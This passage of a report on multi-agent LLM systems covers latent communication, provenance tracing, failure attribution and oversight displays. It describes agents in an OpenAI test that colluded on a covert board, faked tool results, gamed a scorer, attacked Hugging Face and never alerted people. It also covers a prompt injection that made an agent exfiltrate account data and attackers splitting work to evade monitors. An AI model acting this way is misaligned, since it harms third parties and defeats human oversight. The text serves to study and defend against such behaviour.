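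Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this cache into a message. *SkillMem* (2026) and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which both build on the method, describe how it works:

1. The first agent, such as a planner, reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache.
2. It then reasons without choosing words. At each step, the software takes the activations from the top layer, converts them into the form of an input and feeds them back in at the bottom.
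3. The software passes the whole cache, including these silent steps, to the second agent.
4. The second agent adds its own instructions and silent steps to the cache and passes it on. A third agent may do the same.
5. The last agent reads the accumulated cache and writes the answer in words.

The agents in this design are copies of one model, so the second agent can use the first one's cache directly. Different models store information differently, so *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a converter that transforms the sender's cache and merges it into the receiver's.

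Reading agents' activations is attractive because they have far more capacity than text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. An activation with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) also puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude. Much of the extra content may be irrelevant to the receiver, so more capacity doesn't guarantee better decisions.

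*Cache-to-Cache* reports that models consistently got better results, and worked more efficiently, by sharing caches than by exchanging text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested pairs of Qwen3 models in which the receiver lacked the original context, and its method beat both alternatives in 33 of 36 comparisons. But each new pair of models needs its own converter, and a team of five different models has ten pairs.

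*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) provides the most relevant test of shared awareness because it used the 65 hidden-profile tasks of HiddenBench. Specialists running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, each had some of the facts and sent their caches to a coordinator. The coordinator matched the reference answer exactly in 33.8% of tasks and did better than a similar team that exchanged text. The estimated time per task fell from 3.01 seconds with text to 2.38 seconds with caches. Computation was similar, but the specialists sent an average of 279 megabytes of cache, which would take about 2.2 seconds over a link of one gigabit per second. That is more than three times the 0.63 seconds saved. Agents on the same machine may avoid most of that delay.

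Better results also don't prove that the receiver understood the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out that researchers have judged these methods mainly by performance on the final task. The receiver might benefit just from having more numbers to work with. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes three separate questions that audits have raised: whether the presence of a message matters, whether its case-specific content matters, and whether the sender's identity matters. To answer the second, a tester can replace the message with one from a different problem. If the coordinator does just as well with a message about last month's outage, it isn't getting information about the current outage through the channel.

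### What overseers lose, and how they might get it back

In a four-agent chain of this kind, only the last agent writes text. If it orders a rollback at 14:35, an overseer can read the order but not the exchange that led to it. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) notes that someone auditing the transcript would see the action but not the internal state that shaped it. Latent reasoning also weakens the main argument for monitoring traces, because it lets a long chain of reasoning continue without passing through text.

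Builders could save the latent messages and decode them, either by training probes on messages with planted facts or by applying a lens or translator. So far, the evidence that this would work is indirect. Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens to a model processing ordinary text, and silent steps may produce different activations. A decoder for latent messages therefore needs its own tests, including cases in which an agent received a claim and rejected it. Storage is also a practical problem, since a thousand tasks at 279 megabytes each would fill 279 gigabytes.

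Another option is to make the sender attach a text copy. People could read it, but the receiver would still act on the cache, which the text might not match. In the strategic games, the models' verbal answers were usually less accurate than what probes found in their activations. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that a model's reports depend on the small part of its activations in the J-space, while the receiver gets the full cache. A builder can check how much the copy leaves out by giving one coordinator the cache and another only the text. If they often decide differently, the text is missing something important. Writing the copy also takes time, though the receiver doesn't have to wait for it.

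The third answer is to restrict where agents use latent messages. According to *Beyond tokens*, the field has settled on text where people need to oversee the work, such as final answers and justifications, and on latent messages between agents. The paper describes this practice but does not test whether it is safe. The practice also leaves a large gap in oversight, because a team can go wrong long before its final answer. The coordinator's belief about the bank, for example, would have caused harm in the middle of the work.

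A better way to choose between text and cache is to ask whether anyone can check the result without knowing how the agents reached it. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) already treats this as a choice software can make based on available resources, and a builder could add the need for oversight as another factor. Two copies of the log agent could share caches while they search 4,000 lines for the first timeout, because anyone can look up the line they find. The diagnosis, the deletion notice and the rollback order should stay in text.

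## Tracing where information came from and whom it reached

Software can save every message that agents exchange in text, but the saved messages alone don't show which ones a coordinating agent had read when it gave an order, or whether two reports that agree came from the same source. To show this, the software also has to record how the messages and actions connect.

### Building an execution trace

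An execution trace records a whole run, including the model calls, tool calls and messages, not just one agent's reasoning. Each step has an identifier, a link to the step that caused it, and a list of what was in the agent's context window at the time.

Suppose the outage team wants to know whether the database itself has failed. At 14:12 the coordinator asks the log agent and the database agent. A trace of the next few minutes might look like this:

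| Step | Caused by | Agent | Action | Items in context | New item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Coordinator | Asks both agents whether the database is faulty | Alert | Question Q |
| 2 | 1 | Log | Measures query times and posts them in the shared workspace | Q | Reading R: queries take five times as long as usual |
| 3 | 2 | Log | Reports to the coordinator | Q, R | Report A: "probably a database fault" |
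| 4 | 1 | Database | Opens the workspace and reports to the coordinator | Q, R | Report B: "signs of a database fault" |
| 5 | 3, 4 | Coordinator | Orders a switch to the standby database | Alert, Q, A, B | Order D |

The context column shows that the database agent took no measurement of its own. It found the log agent's reading in the workspace and reported what the reading suggested. If you follow only the "caused by" column, the two reports seem to come from separate investigations, because steps 3 and 4 lead back to the coordinator's question by different routes.

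The software has to save the context list at each model call, because the workspace may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If the software summarizes an agent's old messages, the summary is a new item and needs links to the messages it replaced. Otherwise R would disappear from the agent's list even though the summary still contained it.

### Two reports from one reading

A provenance record stores these connections as a graph. W3C PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, builds the graph from three classes. Entities are items of data, such as reading R. Activities are events that use or produce data, such as step 3. Agents are the people or programs responsible. Named relations join them. For example, step 3 *used* R, report A *wasGeneratedBy* step 3, and A *wasAttributedTo* the log agent.

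Tracing the order back to its sources gives two paths:

D → step 5 → A → step 3 → R → step 2

D → step 5 → B → step 4 → R → step 2

Both go through R, which affects how confident the coordinator should be. Say it gave a database fault a 20% chance before the reports came in, and each report is four times likelier if the fault is real than if it isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, here 4, and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). If the reports are independent, the result is

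1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or a probability of 4/5 = 80%

If both only repeat R, the second report adds nothing, because the database agent would have written it after seeing R whether or not there was a fault:

1/4 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 1/2 = 50%

At 80%, switching to the standby database may be sensible. At 50%, the coordinator would probably do better to ask for another measurement first.

The right answer can also lie in between. The database agent might have compared R with the usual load at that hour before agreeing. If, given report A, report B is still twice as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't, the odds are 1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2 and the probability is 67%. The coordinator can't get that factor of two from the graph, but it can see from the graph that it shouldn't assume a factor of four.

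Software can find shared sources by listing everything upstream of each report and looking for overlaps. It has to ignore harmless overlaps, such as question Q, which isn't evidence about the database. The trace also has to be divided into small items. If it stores 4,000 log lines as one item, two agents that read different lines will appear to share a source. The graph won't link two copies of one model that misread separate measurements in the same way.

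*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a related failure in one case study, where later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance.

### Searching the graph in both directions

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover language-model agents. It records each tool run and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. The graph also holds the model's name, provider and settings, so an engineer can trace a surprising decision to the exact prompt and response behind it.

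The model is meant for agent workflows in general, and its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors supply measurements, a physics model predicts what various control settings would do, and another program scores the predictions. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one mistake could affect many later choices. An engineer can trace a bad choice back to the sensor data, or forward to every later choice that relied on it.

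The forward search would be just as useful to the outage team. If the log agent discovers that its measuring tool was broken, a search from R finds both reports and the order, and so identifies everyone who needs a correction.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They didn't measure how much the recording slowed the work, or whether the graph helped engineers find faults faster.

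### Connecting what an agent writes with what it does

A trace made inside the agent's own software records the commands the agent requested, but it may miss what other programs started by those commands do. Suppose the deployment agent writes that it will check which version is in service, then runs a script to do so. If the script also restarts the payment service, the trace may show only that the script ran successfully.

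Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record the agent from outside. They use eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside an operating system's kernel. One set of these programs copies the text passing between the agent and its model, at the point where the encryption library handles it in readable form. Another records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. AgentSight then uses three clues to match the events to the text:

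- The program that caused the event descends from the agent's own process.
- The event came soon after a response from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's stated purpose.

In one test, an agent had to download and build a program. The project's instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model correctly judged that the agent was under attack. In another test, it noticed that an agent was repeating the same failed web search. A third test recorded 3,153 events from six agents working on one code repository. The agents waited for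 each other's file locks and retried, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that clearer roles could save time and tokens.

AgentSight's recording slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it studied a repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% is the average of these. Each task was run three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

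That's a small overhead, but the tests are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the second model would raise an alarm about harmless work. AgentSight can also match events to the wrong response, since an event that follows a response by 300 milliseconds may be unrelated to it. It treats what the model wrote as the agent's intent, but that text may not reflect the intent faithfully. And if the deployment agent asks a remote service to release a new version, only a network connection is visible from the kernel on the agent's machine, so the remote machine needs a recorder too.

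### A common format

A team may use products from several companies, and their records are hard to combine if the products use different names for the same event. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for recording what software does, is working on a common vocabulary for AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans, which are records of single operations, for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. Standard fields record the agent, its version, the conversation, the model, token counts and errors.

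The agent's instructions and the messages it received are opt-in fields, so a default trace can show that the database agent ran at step 4 but not that it had reading R. A builder who wants to catch double counting has to turn those fields on or record the items' identifiers another way.

The conventions aren't stable yet. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41 and notes that they were still in "Development" in May 2026. They have since moved to their own repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, also describes as in development, with new operations for planning and memory. The standard names are still worth using, but the builder should save the version number with each trace, because a search written for one version may miss records from another.

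### What failed runs have in common

Once a builder has traces, someone has to work out what went wrong in the failed runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known list of failure types. Its 14 types came from a close analysis of 150 traces with expert annotators, who agreed well (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A language model then helped label more traces, and the full collection has more than 1,600 from seven software frameworks.

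The 14 types of failure fall into three groups. Problems with the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up just over 40% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for about a third, and poor checking of the work accounted for the rest.

Failure to share information seems to be rare in collections of failed runs. It was among the rarest of the 26 labels that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applied to 3,211 such runs. But it was the main reason that groups of GPT-4.1 agents failed in the hidden-profile tests. The most likely explanation for the difference is that those tests deliberately gave each agent different facts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. It adds failure types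 that arise only when agents have private information or work for different people. Annotators may also overlook a withheld fact, because to notice it they must check what the silent agent had in its context.

A builder whose agents hold different facts should therefore collect failures from those agents instead of relying on published shares. This needn't take many runs. Random samples of 50 from the 3,211 runs contained all the broad categories and about 81% of the detailed labels, though finding 95% of the labels took 500 runs.

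### Finding the agent and step responsible

Diagnosing a single run is harder than sorting many runs into types. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Who&When, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. The model must find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The test contains 184 annotated runs, according to *DeFA* (2026), which also uses it.

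In 2025 the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Zhang and colleagues found that a model was better at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and the step when it went through the log one step at a time.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods on Who&When and on Who&When Pro, a newer set in which researchers planted the errors. The comparison covered 1,228 runs. All eight methods used the same model, Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers, and none was given the correct answer to the task.

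BLADE, the researchers' own method, first has Jev estimate which earlier steps each step depended on. It then checks whether the receiving agent used the information properly in the most likely of these handoffs. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The handoff check places the error in the second step, while a list of dependencies would show only that the two steps were connected. Finally, Jev reads the whole log along with these findings and chooses a step, which can be one that the checks didn't flag.

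| Runs | Errors | Step found, whole log at once | Step found, BLADE | Agent found, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

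BLADE found the most steps on every set, though binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the log that could contain the error, tied with it on the hand-crafted teams and on DyLAN. These are the best results in one comparison using one model, and other models might do better. Even the simplest method, reading the whole log at once, now finds far more steps than the best method did in 2025, so much of the progress probably came from better models. Reading the whole log at once also beat the step-by-step method on average, 52.0% to 48.5%, reversing the 2025 result.

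Planted errors can make diagnosis look easier than it is. In 636 of 811 cases from the Magentic-One runs, the planted step was the only one that didn't match the coordinator's progress record. Guo and colleagues removed this clue before testing, but a method with access to it could score well without diagnosing anything. Results on natural errors are a better guide to how well a method would work on a real team, and on the hand-crafted teams the best methods missed the decisive step more than two-thirds of the time.

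Adding handoff checks raised accuracy on all four sets by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over using dependencies alone. Dependencies alone had raised accuracy on three of the sets and lowered it slightly on the fourth. But in natural failures, a warning from a check is weak evidence that a decision was the decisive error. On Who&When, 11.9% of decisions with a warning were the decisive error, compared with 5.2% of those without one. Replacing the estimated dependencies with ones from a provenance record might help, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this.

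The cause of a failure is also sometimes debatable. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message and that language models used as judges give different causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several perspectives on the same failure. If the log agent misread a measurement and the coordinator failed to check it, a builder would want to fix both.

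### Replaying a decision without a message

A trace can prove that a message entered an agent's context window. It can't prove that the message made a difference, because the agent may have ignored it or already made up its mind. To estimate the message's influence, a builder can run the decision again without it:

1. Restore the coordinator's context from just before the order.
2. Run the model many times and count how often it orders the switch.
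3. Remove the message and run the model the same number of times.
4. Subtract the second rate from the first.

Suppose the coordinator orders the switch in 40 of 50 runs with report A and in 15 of 50 without it. The estimated influence of the report is 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. With ten runs of each kind and the same rates, the margin would be about 38 points. A single replay shows very little, because a language model can decide differently each time even when given the same input.

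Removing one message at a time can also give the wrong answer when two messages share a source. Suppose the coordinator treats reports A and B as independent and orders the switch whenever it estimates the chance of a database fault at 50% or more. With both reports, its estimate is 80%. If the builder removes either one, the estimate falls to 50% and the coordinator still orders the switch, so each report seems to have no influence. With neither report, the estimate is 20% and the coordinator doesn't order the switch. The builder can use the provenance graph to find all the messages derived from R and remove them together.

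A deleted message can leave a visible hole. If the database agent wrote "I agree with the log agent", the coordinator may react to the absence of the log agent's report. The builder can put a neutral message in its place, such as "query times not yet available", and see whether the result holds. (Watson's test of hiding parts of a prompt has the same weakness.)

This kind of replay covers one decision. To find out whether a step caused the whole failure, the builder has to correct that step and let the run continue from there. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this test to define a decisive error, and adds that the failure may become visible at a later step than the one that caused it. The agents will need a copy of the payment system, because a replayed rollback must not touch the real one. Saved tool results are enough only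 until an agent asks for something it didn't ask for the first time.

Replays can also supply training data. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on runs labelled through replay and planted faults. A model like this can suggest a likely cause without a new replay, but the builder should still confirm the suggestion before redesigning the team based on it.

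### Cost, privacy and missing records

Saving a full copy of the context at every step is wasteful. If an agent's context grows by 500 tokens a step for 200 steps, the copies add up to about 10 million tokens, or 40 megabytes at four bytes per token. If the software stores each message once and saves only a list of identifiers at each step, the messages take up 0.4 megabytes.

Replays are much more expensive. Testing 30 messages in a window of 100,000 tokens, with 50 runs for each message and 50 for the original, would require the model to read 155 million tokens. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's diagnoses cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs. It therefore makes sense to pick out a few suspicious messages with a cheap diagnosis and replay only those.

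Many systems save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. If the software decides which traces to keep at the start of each run, it will discard most of the failures too. It's better to hold every trace until the run ends and then keep the traces of all failed and disputed runs, along with some from successful runs for comparison.

Traces can expose private information. The payment team's error messages might include customers' names, and AgentSight records decrypted traffic, which could include passwords. Partly for this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the standard, requires that software capturing prompts and responses let users turn the capture off. If they do, nobody can replay a decision, because the context is missing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the identifiers and links for a long time but delete the text after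 a few days unless someone is investigating the run. The software should also remove passwords and card numbers before writing to the trace.

Gaps in the record can make evidence look stronger than it is. If the database agent had seen R on a dashboard that the software didn't monitor, the graph would contain no link between R and report B. The two reports would seem independent, and the coordinator would again arrive at 80%. The software should label an item "source unknown" when it can't trace the item's origin, so that nobody mistakes a missing link for independence.

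Gaps in a trace are hardest to close when agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach. If the bank's own agent tells the coordinator that the bank's systems are working, the payment company's trace will contain the message but not the evidence behind it. The two companies could agree in advance to attach a source identifier to each report, so that either can spot a shared source without seeing the other's data. Without such an agreement, the coordinator should ask the bank's agent what it checked and when. If it gets no answer, it shouldn't count the report as independent confirmation.

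## Giving overseers a view of the whole group

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI learned a lot about what the others were doing, and about 700 of them later attacked another company. The people overseeing them realised this only after the attack had ended. Overseers can use a saved trace to explain such a failure afterwards, but to stop one, they have to see what the group is doing while it is still working.

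### The Hugging Face incident

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

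Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help on an internal service that the others also used. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

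Some of this was competent teamwork. Agents claimed jobs, asked others to hold off while they worked, and passed on their notes before their time ran out. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how long the group had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and put its own backup in place when no one objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

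But the agents also agreed on something false. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. The agents had found a way to produce the expected answers within hours and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check, and the attack grew out of that effort.

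### What the people in charge knew

OpenAI's staff had seen some warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a security tool's alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

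The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. It was also a failure of shared awareness among people because, as on the Miami flight, the decisive fact was somewhere in the organisation but hadn't reached those who needed it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

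These tests lacked several of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The company had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also lacked the usual system prompts and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI did monitor reasoning traces, but mainly in its internal coding work. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring systems. This goes further than OpenAI's own account, in which it switched off the classifiers on purpose but had not extended much of its trace monitoring to research runs like these.

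OpenAI claims that its current trace monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That's plausible because the traces were explicit, with one agent describing the board as "a covert mailbox among agents". A monitor reading that agent's trace alone could have raised the alarm, so the incident may be stronger evidence of missing monitoring than of the limits of watching agents one at a time.

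However, OpenAI made this claim about an incident it already understood, and Wijk and colleagues had no remit to assess the company's safeguards. The events of 27 June are also a reason for doubt, because the run continued after an alarm went off and people identified the message board. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the person who received it had understood what it meant and been willing to stop the run.

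### What the records showed afterwards

The reasoning traces contained a good deal that the messages left out. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An AI classifier looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many had several motives, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

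No agent in the data alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it; one wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries, most of which were fragments of files. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events across agents. They never found out why a large share of the agents, including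 the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Part of the record was also false. Agents wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer, and at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that an agent had faked. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be right if a log correctly recorded a faked result that an agent received. An overseer would still get a wrong idea of what the agent had done, which is a reason to also record actions from outside the agent's machine.

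Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credit and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The AI analysts missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the first AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

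GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family. This makes the monitor less likely to share the agents' mistakes or side with them, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

### When safe agents make an unsafe group

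Suppose the payment service lets each of ten support agents refund up to £500 without approval. A fraudster sends the same complaint to all ten, and each refunds £400. No agent has broken its limit, but the company has lost £4,000. Anderson calls such safety properties non-compositional, meaning that every member of a group can have one while the group lacks it. He cites a proof-of-concept result in which agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

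His clearest real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to break its work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic had monitoring in place, but it failed to recognise the subtasks as parts of an attack, so the case supports the argument better than the Hugging Face incident does. But people divided up the work deliberately, so the case doesn't show how often agents would do this on their own.

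A calculation shows how watching agents separately can miss what they do together. Suppose there's a 1% chance that a group is working on something unauthorised. A monitor finds an odd request in one agent's log, and such a request is 1.5 times as likely if the group is doing so. In odds, that gives 1/99 × 1.5 = 0.015, or a probability of 1.5%. Nobody would stop the work for that. If the logs of twenty agents each contain an independent sign of the same strength, the result is

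1/99 × 1.5²⁰ = 33.6, or a probability of 97%

A monitor that scores each agent separately would assign each of the twenty cases a probability of 1.5% and dismiss them all. A group monitor can consider the cases together, but it should count signs with a single cause only once, as with the two reports based on one reading. If one broken tool made all twenty agents send the odd request, the probability is still about 1.5%, so a group monitor also needs provenance records to check whether the signs share a cause.

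It's less clear that the OpenAI agents were dangerous only as a group. Anderson notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures fit this, since 93% of the test tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. The board gave agents with a shared problem better tools and an excuse to continue, but it probably didn't make otherwise well-behaved agents start cheating.

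Measures aimed at single agents can therefore still help the group. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task when they had the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. An agent that stays within its task is less likely to find a group to join. OpenAI ran these tests itself after the fact, and they don't show how such an agent would respond to hundreds of peers urging it to help.

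### How much a person can take in

The agents wrote about 63,000 messages on the board in five days, not counting files. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 175 hours to read them all, which is more than four working weeks. Many were in a dense shorthand that the investigators struggled to interpret without the surrounding context. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of such systems.

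The overseer needs a selection, and human-factors researchers have studied what to select. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used model in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It adapts Endsley's three levels to what an agent should show the person supervising it. For the coordinator of the outage team at 14:20, the levels might be:

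1. **What the agent is doing and plans to do.** "I'm having the bank connection reset. I'll roll back to version 51 at 14:35 if that fails."
2. **Why.** "The errors are timeouts, and last month's timeouts came from the bank."
3. **What it expects, and how sure it is.** "The reset will probably work. If it doesn't, a rollback should restore payments within five minutes. I haven't checked the deletion schedule."

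An engineer who reads only the first level could approve the plan without realising it is based on last month's outage. The third level is the most useful here because it shows that nobody has checked the schedule. It's also the hardest to get right, since an agent may not know which of its assumptions it hasn't checked.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended plans. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions. When the display covered more of the model's levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

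But more detail doesn't always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy with advice from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. People who saw the agent's reasoning were less likely to accept bad advice than people who saw none. When the researchers added more information about the reasoning, people accepted bad advice more often than they did with the reasoning alone.

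*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem in experiments where 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. A display that makes people feel well informed can still distract them from a number that looks wrong.

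A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) is also discouraging. Across 106 experiments, people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Giving people explanations made no significant difference. Most of these experiments had one person taking advice from one system. An overseer who has to notice that hundreds of agents have begun working together has a rather different job, so these results may not carry over. They are still a reason to test a display on people before relying on it, and to measure how many errors those people catch rather than how much they like the display.

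False alarms also use up attention. If a monitor checks 20,000 agents every hour and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 200 false alarms an hour. A person will soon start dismissing them. Software can combine alarms that involve the same channel, file or plan, so that 50 agents posting on one unauthorised board produce one urgent alarm instead of 50 minor ones.

### What the view should contain

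An overseer of the outage team could get most of what matters from five entries. At 14:20 they might be:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can't the agents undo? | Database agent deletes the old column at 14:30. Coordinator's rollback at 14:35 needs that column |
| Where do they disagree? | Coordinator and log agent blame the bank. Deployment agent suspects version 52 |
| What do several of them rely on? | Both opinions about the bank rest on last month's outage |
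| What is each agent working on? | All four are trying to restore payments, as assigned |
| Who is talking to whom? | Coordinator with each of the others. No contact outside the team |

The irreversible actions come first because they have deadlines. Each entry should give the agent responsible, the time, and any other plan the action would affect. The software also has to hold the action until a person has had a realistic chance to object. During the OpenAI incident, one agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. Silence should never count as approval for an action like deleting the column.

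The entry for disagreement should include refusals. One OpenAI agent recognised that another was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part, but nobody saw that decision at the time. If one agent on a team refuses to join in what the others are doing, an overseer should hear about it at once, because a refusal is quick to check and may be the clearest warning available. A lack of disagreement can also be informative. Hundreds of agents relied on the same wrong belief about the scorer, which an engineer at OpenAI could have recognised as an error immediately.

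The fourth entry compares what each agent is doing with its assigned task. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A simple chart would show a change like that, which isn't visible in any individual message. To produce the chart, software has to classify the agents' activity, and some of its classifications will be wrong. It's more reliable for detecting that hundreds of agents have changed direction than for judging what any one of them is doing.

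The list of contacts is most useful when the builder has decided in advance which agents should be in contact. Heavy traffic among the outage team's agents is normal during an outage, but a single message between agents that are supposed to be isolated justifies an alarm. The software should check for contact through files and other shared services as well as official messages, though it can do this only for the services it records.

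Each entry should link to the messages, traces and context windows behind it, so that an engineer can check a claim before acting on it. The software should take entries from its own records where it can. The deletion time can come from the schedule, but "coordinator blames the bank" requires a model to interpret text, so the display should mark it as an interpretation. If agents exchange latent messages, several of the entries would have gaps.

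A builder can test overseers the same way as agents. During a practice outage, the builder hides the display and asks the engineer on duty which actions are irreversible, which agents disagree and what the agents plan to do next. The builder can also plant a conflict between two plans and time how long the engineer takes to notice it. If people do no better with the display than with a plain list of messages, the display needs redesigning.

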